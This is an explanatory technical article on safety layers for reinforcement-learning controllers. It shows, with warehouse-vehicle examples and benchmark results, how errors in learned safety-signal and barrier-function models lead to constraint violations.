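# Errors in learned safety-layer models and the constraint violations they cause

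## How does a safety layer correct an action, and what must it learn?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller observes its situation, acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many repetitions shifts its behaviour toward whatever earns more reward. On a physical machine, some of the errors are dangerous. Engineers can penalise collisions or overheating, but the machine then has to collide or overheat many times before the penalty has much effect on the controller's behaviour.

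A safety layer is a small computation between the controller and the machine. It compares the predicted result of each action with a limit and changes the action if the prediction crosses that limit. An early version, *OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017), was designed for a robot arm whose constraints engineers had written by hand. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Emam, Notomista and colleagues, 2021) described the approach as increasingly common. In many later designs, the prediction comes from a model learned from data, so the layer is only as reliable as that model.

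### A vehicle and a wall

In a simple example, a small warehouse vehicle is driving toward a wall, and its computer reads the sensors and issues a command ten times a second. The *state*, s, describes the situation at that moment, here the vehicle's position and speed. The *action*, a, is the command. We assume for now that it has two components, a speed toward the wall and a speed sideways, and that the vehicle holds both for the next tenth of a second. The *policy*, μ, is the rule that turns a state into an action μ(s). It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to raise the total reward.

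A *safety signal* is a measured quantity that must stay within a limit at every step. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, give the temperatures and pressures in a data centre's cooling system as examples, along with the angles and torques of a robot. For the vehicle, let the signal be its position along the line to the wall. The wall stands at 10 metres and the limit is 9.5. Writing c̄(s) for the signal in state s, C for the limit and s′ for the next state, the constraint is

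c̄(s′) ≤ C, at every step.

This requirement is stricter than a limit on an average. A vehicle that stops in time on 99 runs out of 100 has a good average but has still broken the constraint. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, likewise require the constraint to hold at each step, on every trajectory, from every starting state of interest.

### The linear safety-signal model

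To test an action before the vehicle carries it out, the layer needs a prediction of c̄(s′). Dalal and colleagues use

c̄(s′) ≈ c̄(s) + g(s; w)·a.

The first term is the current signal, which a sensor supplies, and the second is the predicted change. The vector g(s; w) has one entry for each component of the action, giving how much the signal rises per unit of that component. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A neural network with weights w, called the *constraint-sensitivity model*, computes this vector from the state. The vector can depend on the state in complicated ways, but for a fixed state the prediction is linear in the action. This simplification suits some machines better than others.

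For the vehicle, g is easy to write down without a neural network. Driving forward at 1 metre per second for a tenth of a second adds 0.1 metres, and driving sideways adds nothing, so g = (0.1, 0). In a cooling plant, the effect of a command on a temperature can be much harder to derive by hand, which makes learning it attractive.

The training data are records of single steps, each consisting of a state, the action taken and the state that followed. Training picks the weights w that minimise

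Σ [c̄(s′) − (c̄(s) + g(s; w)·a)]²,

where the sum runs over all the records. The expression in square brackets is the *model error* on one record, the true next value of the signal minus the predicted one. This is ordinary least squares, with a neural network supplying the coefficients.

The method needs to model only the signal, not the whole next state, and it uses a separate network for each signal. It does not require knowing how the recorded actions were chosen, which matters because industrial plant logs often come from human operators or from old software whose logic is hard to describe. Dalal and colleagues generated their own records by taking random actions in 1,000 episodes per task, each ending at a time limit or at the first violation. They fitted the model once, before policy training began, and did not update it afterward.

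### Projecting the action

With the model in hand, the layer solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

minimise ½‖a − μ(s)‖² over a, subject to c̄(s) + g(s)·a ≤ C.

The weights w are now fixed, so the notation omits them. The term ‖a − μ(s)‖ is the straight-line distance between the executed action and the policy's proposed action. The layer therefore returns the closest action that satisfies the model's version of the constraint, an operation called *action projection*. If the proposed action already satisfies that constraint, the layer leaves it unchanged.

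If it does not, the answer has a closed form:

λ = max(0, [c̄(s) + g(s)·μ(s) − C] / [g(s)·g(s)])

a* = μ(s) − λ g(s).

The numerator of λ is the predicted overshoot, the amount by which the model predicts the proposed action would push the signal past its limit. The correction moves the action in the direction opposite to g(s), which lowers the predicted signal most for a given size of change. Moving by −λg(s) lowers the prediction by λ times g(s)·g(s). Setting that equal to the overshoot and solving for λ gives the formula. The max sets λ to zero when the model predicts no overshoot, which leaves the action unchanged.

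Suppose the vehicle is at 9.2 metres and the policy proposes moving at 4 metres per second toward the wall and 1 sideways. The model predicts a next position of 9.2 + 0.4 = 9.6 metres, which is 0.1 past the 9.5-metre limit. Since g·g = 0.01, λ is 0.1 / 0.01 = 10 and the corrected action is (4 − 10 × 0.1, 1) = (3, 1). The correction reduces the speed toward the wall just enough to bring the predicted position back to 9.5 metres and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

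With several constraints, the layer computes a λ for each and applies only the correction with the largest λ. The result is exact as long as at most one constraint is active, meaning that it restricts the solution. Dalal and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for a machine avoiding obstacles, since usually a single obstacle is nearest. In a corner, though, both walls may restrict the action. A general solver for quadratic programs (problems with a quadratic objective and linear constraints) can handle that case, or one can train a single model on the distance to the nearer wall.

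The correction takes little computation because the model is linear in the action. Dalal and colleagues also tried a network that takes the state and the action together, but finding the correction then required gradient descent at every step, with a penalty weight to tune for each constraint and no guarantee of reaching the best solution. With the linear model, the correction takes a few lines of arithmetic and is differentiable almost everywhere, so policy training can pass gradients through it.

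The closed form is still in use. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) applies a one-constraint projection to a four-legged robot, with a learned score in place of a sensor reading. The score estimates whether the robot will avoid failure over the next stretch of steps, and its gradient with respect to the action serves as g(s).

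### Filtering with a barrier function

The other common design predicts the whole next state and applies a test to that. The model has the form

s′ ≈ f(s) + G(s)a.

Here f(s) is the state that would follow if the action were zero, so it includes the *drift*, the change that happens regardless of the action. G(s) is a matrix that converts the action into changes in each part of the state. (Many papers write it as a small g, but it is different from the sensitivity vector above.) *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) starts from a rough engineering model of f and G, which might ignore friction. It then adds a correction d(s), learned from the differences between the predicted states and the states that actually follow.

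The test uses a *control barrier function*, h(s), which is non-negative exactly on the set of states that count as safe. To make the vehicle more realistic, suppose its action sets its acceleration instead of its speed. *Control Barrier Functions*, the 2019 overview by Ames, Coogan and colleagues, includes a barrier from the car-following literature, which is the remaining distance minus a fixed time multiplied by the speed. If the fixed time is 1.8 seconds, then h = D − 1.8v, where D is the distance left to the 9.5-metre limit and v is the speed. The vehicle therefore counts as safe while it is at least 1.8 seconds of travel from the limit at its current speed.

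The condition on each action is

h(s′) ≥ (1 − η) h(s), with η between 0 and 1.

The safety value h may fall in one step by at most a fraction η of its current value. This allows a large decrease far from danger, a small one near the edge, and none at h = 0, so h never turns negative if it starts non-negative. Control theorists call the set of states where h ≥ 0 forward invariant, because a system that starts in the set stays in it. With η = 1, the condition requires only that h(s′) be non-negative, which for h = C − c̄ is the per-step constraint of the linear safety layer. In the continuous-time version from Ames and colleagues, the rate of change of h must stay above −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

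If h is linear in the state apart from a constant, as Cheng and colleagues assume, substituting the model into the condition gives an inequality that is linear in the action. The filter then looks for the smallest correction u, together with a slack ε, such that

h(f(s) + G(s)(μ(s) + u) + d(s)) ≥ (1 − η) h(s) − ε

and the final action μ(s) + u stays within what the motors and brakes can deliver. The slack measures how far the action falls short of the condition. It carries an enormous penalty, of the order of 10¹², so the solver uses it only when no available action will do. Cheng and colleagues put their best estimate of d(s) into the inequality and tighten it further to allow for uncertainty in that estimate.

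Suppose the vehicle is 4 metres from the limit, moving at 2 metres per second, and the policy proposes to hold that speed. Then h = 4 − 3.6 = 0.4. With η = 0.2, h must be at least 0.32 at the next step, a tenth of a second later, but holding the speed would reduce it to 0.2. By the equations of motion, the filter must brake at about 0.65 metres per second squared to keep h at 0.32. A check on the next position alone would not have changed the action, because the vehicle would still be almost 4 metres from the limit.

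### What certification covers

A *certified action* is one that the model predicts to be safe. The inequality that the layer enforces applies to the model's output. *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two rates of change for the barrier function, one from the real machine's dynamics and one from the model's. The difference between them can depend on the action as well as the state. For example, if the model underestimates a vehicle's mass, it overestimates the deceleration that a given braking force produces, and this error grows with the force. A corrected action usually lies exactly on the predicted limit, which leaves no margin for such an error. Ju and colleagues note that a mismatched model can also turn the correction in the wrong direction.

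Mathematical safety guarantees still depend on the model. Yun and colleagues prove that their policies are safe, but the proof assumes known, deterministic dynamics. If a learned model replaces the known dynamics and its error is not bounded, the proof establishes safety only under the learned model.

Even with a perfect model, a safety layer could fail in two other ways. First, an action can be safe at the next step but make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a vehicle can brake at no more than 2 metres per second squared. At 4 metres per second, it needs 4 metres to stop. If it is 3 metres from the limit, its next position is still well within bounds, but it can no longer stop in time. This problem grows quickly with speed, because doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance.

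Dalal and colleagues account for inertia by setting the limit slightly tighter than the true one, and they restrict their method to systems in which an adjustment over one or a few steps is enough. A more systematic approach is to build the barrier from an emergency manoeuvre. Ames and colleagues describe a barrier whose value in each state is the smallest clearance the system would reach if it began the manoeuvre immediately. Vamsi (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, trains a neural barrier on the same principle, so a state counts as safe only if some manoeuvre within the actuators' limits can still avoid violating the constraint. Yun and colleagues learn a backup policy that steers the system into a small region where a controller is known to keep it safe, and they accept an action only if the policy can still reach that region afterwards.

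Actuator limits can also make the correction fail. The closed-form projection does not include them, so if the vehicle has reached 9.7 metres, the formula gives a reverse speed of 2 metres per second. A vehicle that can reverse at only 1 metre per second will still be past the line at the next step, however accurate the model. When no available action satisfies the constraints, an optimisation problem that includes the limits, as Cheng and colleagues' does, is *infeasible*, and the slack determines how far the filter relaxes the safety constraint. For this reason, the definition of a control barrier function requires that every safe state have at least one permitted action that meets the condition. The 1.8-second barrier meets this requirement only at some speeds. At h = 0 it requires braking of roughly v/1.8, which is about 1.1 metres per second squared at a speed of 2 metres per second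 and 2.2 at a speed of 4, so brakes limited to 2 metres per second squared are too weak at the higher speed.

Better data can reduce only part of the model's error, and they cannot shorten the stopping distance. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing how well the brakes grip on a floor where the vehicle has never driven, and more data can reduce it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the system itself, such as wheel slip that varies unpredictably from one step to the next, and remains however much data is collected. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) set out these standard definitions in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Young (2026) adds in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that, in some cases, unlimited data from the usual source leave epistemic uncertainty unchanged, while a single observation from elsewhere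 removes it. This matters for a machine that learns from its own logs, because a million slow runs on dry concrete may provide no information about braking on a wet floor.

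## How does an error in the model become a violation?

A safety layer can let an unsafe action through unchanged, or correct an action and still leave it unsafe. In both cases, the size of the violation follows from the model's error at the action the machine carries out.

Comparing the learned model with the real system requires two symbols. From here on, g(s) is the true sensitivity of the signal to the action, and ĝ(s), with a hat, is the learned one that the layer uses in its predictions. The model error at an action a is

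e(a) = c̄(s′) − [c̄(s) + ĝ(s)·a].

A positive error means that the signal ends up higher than predicted.

### From model error to violation

When the layer corrects an action, it brings the predicted next signal exactly to C. Putting C in place of the square brackets gives

c̄(s′) − C = e(a*).

The true signal therefore exceeds the limit by the model error at the corrected action. An error of +0.05 produces a violation of 0.05, and a negative error leaves the signal below the limit.

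If the layer leaves the proposed action unchanged, there is usually some room for error. Call the distance between the predicted signal and the limit the headroom. Then

c̄(s′) − C = e(μ(s)) − headroom, where headroom = C − c̄(s) − ĝ(s)·μ(s),

and a violation needs an error larger than the headroom. A vehicle with a predicted position of 5.2 metres and a limit of 9.5 can tolerate a very bad prediction.

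The linear layer starts from the measured signal at every step, so a violation at one step does not add to the next, provided the actuators can deliver the correction. With a barrier filter, errors can build up. Suppose model error leaves the safety value h up to ε lower than predicted at each step. Once h is negative, the filter's condition requires h to recover a fraction η of the deficit at each step. In the worst case, the recovery and the error balance at h = −ε/η. The violation is then equal to the one-step error for η = 1 and five times as large for η = 0.2.

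In *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety* (2020), Taylor, Singletary and colleagues prove a continuous-time version. If h starts above −δ/κ, the filter keeps the predicted rate of change of h above −κh, and the error in that rate never exceeds δ, then h cannot fall below −δ/κ. As in the linear layer, the relevant error is the one at the applied action. They measured this error on a Segway, in simulation and on hardware. In both cases, adding learned corrections to the engineering model reduced the largest error and so raised the guaranteed lower bound on h.

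He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, work out how much to allow for error in a filter that scores each state and action directly, without predicting the next state. Their result covers a score learned from a known barrier function and wrong by at most ε everywhere. In the notation used here, the designer must tighten the limit on the state by 2(1 − η)/η times ε, which is 8ε for η = 0.2, and loosen the filter's own condition by 9ε so that some action always satisfies it. As η approaches zero, the required tightening grows without bound and can leave no safe states.

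### Splitting the error

The true next signal has four parts:

c̄(s′) = c̄(s) + b(s) + g(s)·a + r(s, a).

Here b(s) is the drift and r(s, a) is the linearization remainder, the part of the action's effect that no linear model can represent. Subtracting the prediction leaves

e(a) = (g(s) − ĝ(s))·a + b(s) + r(s, a).

Drift and curvature can be large, but setting both to zero makes it easier to see what errors in the learned sensitivity do by themselves. The size of the remaining term has a simple upper bound:

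|(g − ĝ)·a| ≤ ‖g − ĝ‖ ‖a‖.

The two sides are equal when the action points along the sensitivity error or directly against it. The same error in ĝ can therefore cause a larger violation when the action is larger. A similar term appears in barrier filters. *Safe Control Synthesis with Uncertain Dynamics and Constraints* (Long, Dhiman and colleagues, 2022) starts from worst-case bounds on the errors in the dynamics, the barrier and its gradient. In the resulting safety condition, the action appears inside a norm as well as linearly, so the allowance for error depends on the size of the action.

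Suppose the current signal is 0.6 and the limit is 1.0. The true sensitivity is g = (1.0, 0.5), the learned one is ĝ = (0.8, 0.2), and the policy proposes the action (0.8, 0.6).

- Predicted signal for the proposed action: 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.36
- Multiplier: λ = 0.36 / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.36 / 0.68 ≈ 0.529
- Corrected action: (0.8 − 0.529 × 0.8, 0.6 − 0.529 × 0.2) ≈ (0.376, 0.494)
- Predicted signal for the corrected action: 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.376 + 0.2 × 0.494 ≈ 1.00
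- True signal for the corrected action: 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.376 + 0.5 × 0.494 ≈ 1.22

The violation of 0.22 is the dot product of the sensitivity error (0.2, 0.3) and the corrected action. The bound gives 0.361 × 0.621 ≈ 0.224, which is close to the actual violation because the error and the action point in nearly the same direction. The correction still helped, since the proposed action would have raised the signal to 1.7. With the true sensitivity, the layer would have output (0.24, 0.32) and the signal would have reached exactly 1.0.

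The learned vector in this example has a length of 0.82 instead of 1.12 and points about 12.5 degrees away from the true one. Fixing only its direction would leave a violation of 0.14, and fixing only its length would leave one of 0.08.

### Errors of scale

Suppose the learned sensitivity has the right direction but the wrong length, so that ĝ = kg for some positive k. An active correction produces a predicted change of C − c̄(s). The true change is therefore

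(C − c̄(s)) / k.

If k is less than 1, the model underestimates the sensitivity and the signal rises too far. Suppose the warehouse vehicle is at 9.2 metres, its limit is 9.5, and the model has learned a sensitivity of 0.05 metres for each metre per second, half the true value of 0.1. If the policy proposes 4 metres per second, the model predicts 9.4 metres, so the layer does nothing and the vehicle ends up at 9.6. If the policy proposes 8 metres per second, the layer reduces the speed to 6 and the vehicle ends up at 9.8 metres, which is in effect the limit the layer is enforcing.

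If k is greater than 1, the layer is too cautious while the signal is below the limit and corrects too weakly once the signal is above it. Suppose the vehicle has reached 9.7 metres, the policy proposes standing still, and the model has learned twice the true sensitivity. The layer commands a reverse speed of 1 metre per second when 2 are needed, so the vehicle backs up only to 9.6 metres.

As long as every step needs a correction, each correction multiplies the distance from the limit by 1 − 1/k. For k = 2, the excess halves at each step but never reaches zero. For k = ½, the factor is −1, so the vehicle swings between 9.2 and 9.8 metres. For smaller k, the swings grow until the actuators reach their limits.

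Overestimated sensitivity can also cause a violation from inside the safe set if the signal would cross the limit without any action. Castañeda and colleagues simulated a car approaching a slower vehicle. The car had twice the mass and twice the rolling resistance that its model assumed. These errors cancel in the drift, which depends on resistance divided by mass, but braking has only half the predicted effect. With a filter based on this model, the car broke the 1.8-second distance rule after about 7 seconds.

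### Errors of direction and sign

Control theorists can describe a scale error as an uncertain gain between the commanded input and the one that reaches the machine. With several inputs, part of one command can also act through another input, and the learned sensitivity may then point in the wrong direction. *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Sector-Bounded Uncertainties* (2021) includes this coupling between inputs in its model.

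Suppose the vehicle's wheels are slightly out of line, so each metre per second of sideways speed moves it 0.02 metres toward the wall in one step. The true sensitivity is (0.1, 0.02), but the model has learned (0.1, 0). At 9.2 metres, the policy proposes 4 metres per second forward and 5 sideways. The layer reduces the forward speed to 3, predicting 9.5 metres, but the vehicle reaches 9.6. Because the learned sideways entry is zero, the layer never changes the sideways speed, and the violation grows in proportion to that speed.

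A direction error also makes the correction less effective. Moving the action by −λĝ changes the true signal by −λ g·ĝ. If the two vectors have equal lengths and differ by an angle θ, the correction achieves only a fraction cos θ of the predicted reduction. This fraction is half at 60 degrees and zero at 90, and beyond 90 degrees the correction raises the signal.

In the extreme case, the learned sensitivity has the wrong sign. If it is (−0.1, 0), the model predicts that driving forward takes the vehicle away from the wall, so the layer approves any forward speed while the vehicle is below the limit. Suppose the vehicle is at 9.7 metres and the policy proposes reversing at 3 metres per second, which would bring it safely back to 9.4. The model predicts 10.0, so the layer replaces the command with 2 metres per second forward, and the vehicle moves to 9.9 metres. If the policy keeps trying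 to reverse, the next correction is 4 metres per second forward, and the vehicle hits the wall.

### Sensitivity close to zero

The length of a correction is the predicted overshoot divided by ‖ĝ‖, so a very small learned sensitivity can produce a very large correction. This happens only when the signal is already over the limit, or when the model includes a drift that would take it over. Otherwise, with a sensitivity near zero, the model predicts almost no change, so the layer does not intervene.

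Suppose the signal is 0.05 over the limit, the learned sensitivity is (0.008, 0.006) and the policy proposes zero. The formula returns (−4, −3). If each actuator accepts only values between −1 and 1, clipping each component separately gives (−1, −1), which points in a different direction. The predicted signal is still above the limit, and the true excess is the remaining predicted excess plus the model error. Learned sensitivities this small may also be mostly noise, in which case the layer issues a full-strength command in an almost arbitrary direction.

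A perfect model can have the same problem. Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortés (2023), in *Continuity and Boundedness of Minimum-Norm CBF-Safe Controllers*, study a system whose position and velocity must stay inside a circle. In one example, the effect of the force falls with the square of the velocity as the system slows. Near the edge of the allowed positions, at low speed, the smallest force that satisfies the barrier condition grows without limit, so no controller with limited force can satisfy the condition there. If the force has its full effect at every speed, the required force stays bounded.

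*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) avoids the division. Its safety layer moves the action in small steps along the gradient of a learned cost, with the gradient rescaled so that its largest component is 1. With a step size of 0.05 and at most 20 steps, no component of the action can change by more than 1. However, the layer may run out of steps before it reaches an action predicted to be safe, and rescaling does not correct a gradient that points in the wrong direction.

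### Four kinds of mistaken decision

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) distinguishes a filter's monitor, which decides whether a proposed action preserves safety, from its intervention scheme, which replaces an action that fails the test. A projection layer uses the same learned model for both, so a model error can cause a wrong decision about whether to intervene, a wrong replacement action, or both.

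| Mistake | Proposed action | Response of the layer | Executed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed intervention | Unsafe | Leaves it unchanged | Unsafe |
| Insufficient correction | Unsafe | Changes it | Unsafe |
| Harmful correction | Safe | Changes it | Unsafe |
| Needless correction | Safe | Changes it | Safe |

The vehicle that drives on at 4 metres per second is an example of a missed intervention, and the numerical example with the true value of 1.22 shows an insufficient correction. Replacing a safe reverse command with a forward one is a harmful correction. A needless correction violates no constraint, but it changes the action that the policy had chosen for its reward.

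A correction is harmful only if the signal ends up lower than predicted for the proposed action and higher than predicted for the corrected one. With a single constraint, a linear system and no drift, this can happen only if the true and learned sensitivities point more than 90 degrees apart. Insufficient corrections don't require such a large angle.

When a safety layer corrects an action on a real machine, the log contains the result of the corrected action but not of the proposed one, which never ran. If a violation follows, engineers therefore cannot always tell whether the correction was insufficient or harmful. In a simulator, they can reset the state and try both actions.

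### How often corrected actions violate the limit

A corrected action breaks the constraint whenever e(a*) is positive, however small. If the errors at corrected actions are symmetric around zero, so that an error of +0.02 is as likely as one of −0.02, about half of all active corrections end in a violation. Halving every error would halve the size of these violations without changing their number.

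This result requires positive and negative errors to be equally common at the corrected actions, which symmetry of the errors there ensures. A mean error of zero is not enough. If nine errors are +0.01 and one is −0.09, the mean is zero but nine corrections out of ten fail. A model can also meet the requirement on its training data without meeting it at the corrected actions.

One reason a model error leads to a violation is that the layer uses the faulty model to choose the action. Suppose the true sensitivity is (1, 0), and training produces either (1, 0.5) or (1, −0.5) with equal probability, so the learned vector is right on average. The signal is 0.6, the limit is 1.0 and the policy proposes (0.8, 0). Both models predict the result of this action correctly. But with either model, the layer applies part of the correction to the second component, which has no real effect, and reduces the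 first only to 0.48. The true signal is then 1.08, which is above the limit.

Selection also matters for uncorrected actions, because an unsafe proposal passes unchanged only if the model underestimates its effect. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) describes the same problem in choosing strategies under a budget. Even if each strategy's cost estimate is unbiased, keeping only strategies whose estimated cost fits the budget favours those with underestimated costs, an effect statisticians call the optimizer's curse.

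Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, measured how often learned constraints fail in three engineering problems involving a methane reactor, a chemical plant and a water network. A solver minimised a cost subject to the learned constraint, much as a safety layer minimises the change to an action. Without a margin, the solver's answers violated the true constraint in 48.8%, 36.6% and 50.7% of cases. Training had favoured overestimating the constraint at most of the training points, but this gave little protection at the points the solver chose.

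Adding a margin large enough to cover the model's error on about 90% of random inputs barely helped, with violation rates of 48.5%, 35.2% and 48.5%. In further tests on the reactor and the chemical plant, Thind and colleagues compared the solver's answers with random points equally close to the predicted boundary. In almost every run, the margin covered the error 12 to 70 percentage points less often at the solver's answers than at the random points, so being near the boundary did not fully explain the failures.

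Dalal and colleagues reported in 2018 that their safety layer had no violations in any of ten training runs on each of four simulated tasks. To allow for inertia, they set the layer's limits inside the real ones, by 0.1 for a ball in a box one unit wide and by 0.05 for a spaceship in a corridor of the same width. An active correction then causes a real violation only if the model error is larger than that gap. The ball or spaceship could therefore have crossed the layer's own limit many times without a recorded violation.

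## When is a linear model of the safety signal too simple?

With enough data and a large enough network, the learned sensitivity ĝ(s) can reach the best possible vector for every state, but the linearization remainder r(s, a) and the drift b(s) can still contribute to the model error. Both follow from the form of the prediction, c̄(s) + ĝ(s)·a. For a fixed state, this is a straight line (or a plane, with two action components) that equals the current signal at zero action. If the true response curves, or has a different value at zero action, no choice of weights removes the error.

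### Curvature in the action's effect

Let g(s) be the slope of the next signal at zero action. Taylor's theorem then limits the size of the remainder:

|r(s, a)| ≤ ½ M ‖a‖².

Here M is the largest curvature (second derivative) of the next signal in any direction, over all actions between zero and a. Doubling the action quadruples the bound, so a model that is accurate for small actions can be badly wrong for large ones.

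Suppose the action a has one component, the next signal is 0.5 + a + 0.3a² and the limit is 1. The slope at zero is 1 and the second derivative is 0.6, so the bound on the linear model's error is 0.3a². The policy proposes an action of 0.9. The linear model predicts a signal of 1.4, so the layer reduces the action to 0.5, where the prediction is exactly 1. The true signal there is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.075 = 1.075. The violation equals the model error at the corrected action, as it does for any active correction, and here all of that error comes from curvature. The largest safe action is about 0.44.

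The effect of the error also depends on which way the curve bends. A curve that bends upward lies above its tangent line, so in this example every active correction to a nonzero action ends in a violation. If the curve bent downward, as in 0.5 + a − 0.3a², the same correction would leave the signal at 0.925, and the layer would have restricted the action more than necessary.

More training data may not help. In this example, least squares gives the slope

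ĝ = 1 + 0.3 · E[a³] / E[a²],

where E stands for the average over the training actions. If those actions are symmetric about zero, every positive a³ cancels a negative one, and the slope is exactly 1 however many records there are. The quadratic term still leaves a trace in the data. For actions spread evenly between −1 and 1, the true signal is on average 0.1 higher than predicted, but the model has no parameter that could represent this. Symmetric training actions are easy to come by. Dalal and colleagues trained on uniformly random actions, and in their spaceship tasks each component ranged from −1 to 1.

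Adding a constant to the model would correct its average error. The fitted line becomes 0.6 + a, the layer returns an action of 0.4, and the true signal is 0.948, which is safe. But the constant is right only on average. If the current signal were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the layer would allow an action of 0.8 and the true signal would reach 1.092, above the limit of 1.

### The missing drift

At zero action, the linear model predicts that the signal will not change. This is false for anything that is already moving. Take the warehouse vehicle whose action sets its acceleration. If it is moving toward the wall at speed v, its position after a step of length T is

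p + vT + ½aT².

The drift is vT, the distance the vehicle travels in one time step T at its current speed v. At 2 metres per second and a step of 0.1 seconds, the drift is 0.2 metres, while full braking at 2 metres per second squared changes the next position by only 0.01 metres. If the vehicle is at 9.4 metres and the policy proposes zero acceleration, the linear model, which omits the drift, predicts a next position of 9.4 metres. The safety layer therefore allows the action, and the vehicle reaches 9.6 metres, past its limit of 9.5 metres.

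Training can also push the drift into the wrong place. For a given state, least squares without a drift term gives

ĝ = g + b · E[a] / E[a²].

With symmetric actions, the second term is zero, so the learned sensitivity is correct and the model lacks only the drift. If the records instead come from a driver who only accelerates, with actions spread evenly between 0 and 2, the second term is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, and the learned sensitivity is 0.155 when the true value is 0.005. A layer using this model would overestimate the effect of braking by a factor of 31.

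To repair this, the network gets one more output, b̂(s), which the layer adds to the predicted overshoot in the formula for λ. The rest of the closed form stays the same. Barrier filters already include the drift in their model f(s).

With a drift term, the layer can predict the danger, but possibly too late for the vehicle to stop. At 9.4 metres, the improved model correctly predicts 9.6 metres, and the layer commands braking of 20 metres per second squared, ten times what the vehicle can deliver. At this speed the vehicle needs a metre to stop. The layer therefore needs either a limit set about a metre further in or a constraint that includes speed, such as the barrier functions described earlier.

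### Delays, contacts and long control intervals

Inertia makes an action's effect on position small at first. If a motor takes longer than one step to respond, the true one-step sensitivity is zero. A perfectly trained model would then give the safety layer no information about how to correct the action, even if that action determines the machine's position five steps later.

Contacts cause a different problem. A walking robot's leg cannot push the body until the foot touches the ground. Suppose an action affects the signal only above 0.4, so that the next signal is 0.5 + 2·max(0, a − 0.4). With training actions spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best linear fit has a slope of 0.432. For a proposed action of 0.9, it predicts 0.5 + 0.432·0.9 = 0.89. This is below the limit of 1, so the layer lets the action through, but the true signal is 1.5. The Taylor bound does not help here because the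 curvature is infinite at the point of contact.

When the control interval is long, the components of an action have time to interact. Suppose a vehicle is driving parallel to a wall and holds a forward speed v and a turn rate ω for an interval T. It moves roughly ½vωT² toward the wall. At 4 metres per second and 1 radian per second, it moves 2 centimetres in 0.1 seconds and about half a metre in 0.5 seconds. If the training data contain forward and reverse speeds equally often, and left and right turns equally often, least squares sets the sensitivities to v and ω to zero, and the safety layer would never correct a turn into the wall.

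The linear model works much better over short steps without contacts. Acceleration is proportional to force, so over a short step the next position of many machines is close to a constant plus a multiple of the action. Dalal and colleagues defend their model on similar grounds, noting that linear approximations of nonlinear systems have worked well in fields like aircraft design. On these machines the drift is usually the larger omission, because it grows in proportion to T while the effect of a force on position grows with T².

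### The Ball and Spaceship results

The four tasks on which Dalal and colleagues reported no violations suit the linear model to different degrees. In the two Ball tasks, the action sets the velocity of a ball that moves in one or three dimensions. The ball's next position is therefore nearly its current one plus a multiple of the action, which the model can represent. In the two Spaceship tasks, the action fires thrusters that push a ship through a corridor or around a diamond-shaped arena. The ship coasts when the thrusters are off, and the model has no term for this motion.

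Even so, a network with only ten hidden units prevented violations in all four tasks. The comparison method penalised the policy for coming close to the walls. Dalal and colleagues tried six widths for the penalty zone, and with each width a significant share of episodes ended in a violation.

The ship probably stayed safe without a drift term because the limits were set inside the real boundary. Before the ship reaches the inner limit, the layer underestimates how far it will coast. Once the ship crosses that limit, the current signal alone exceeds C, so the layer commands a thrust back toward the middle that increases with the excess. This is enough if the ship, which damping also slows, stops within the 0.05 gap between the inner limit and the real boundary. A faster or heavier ship would need a wider gap.

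### Legged robots in GUARD

Later benchmarks included robots that a linear model fits much less well. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024) compared eight algorithms on robots ranging from a simple point to a four-legged "Ant" with eight joint torques. All eight algorithms used the same base learning method and the same size of policy network. For the safety layer, the first third of training ran without any constraint and supplied the data for the linear model.

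In the Goal task, the robot must reach a series of targets while staying out of eight hazard zones. The table gives the average cost per episode at the end of training, over two random seeds. The last column shows results for the Unrolling Safety Layer, the gradient-based layer from *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*.

| Robot | No safety layer | Linear safety layer | Unrolling Safety Layer |
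|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Three-joint arm | 23.9 | 0.5 | 8.7 |
| Point | 7.5 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Swimmer | 11.4 | 4.4 | 10.2 |
| Six-joint arm | 15.0 | 14.2 | 9.4 |
| Hopper | 7.3 | 8.9 | 8.2 |
| Humanoid | 8.2 | 10.1 | 9.3 |
| Walker | 9.8 | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Ant | 8.0 | 46.0 | 9.2 |

The linear layer reduced the cost for all five robots without legs and raised it for all four robots with legs. With two seeds, the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the same split appeared when the hazards slowly chased the robot. On the Ant, the layer multiplied the cost by almost six and cut the reward from 59 to 24.

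Zhao and colleagues attribute the Ant result to the linear model, which they consider too inaccurate for such strongly nonlinear dynamics. The pattern across robots fits this explanation, because legs make and break contact with the ground at every stride. The number of actuators matters less, because the Walker has ten, yet its cost rose by only 30%.

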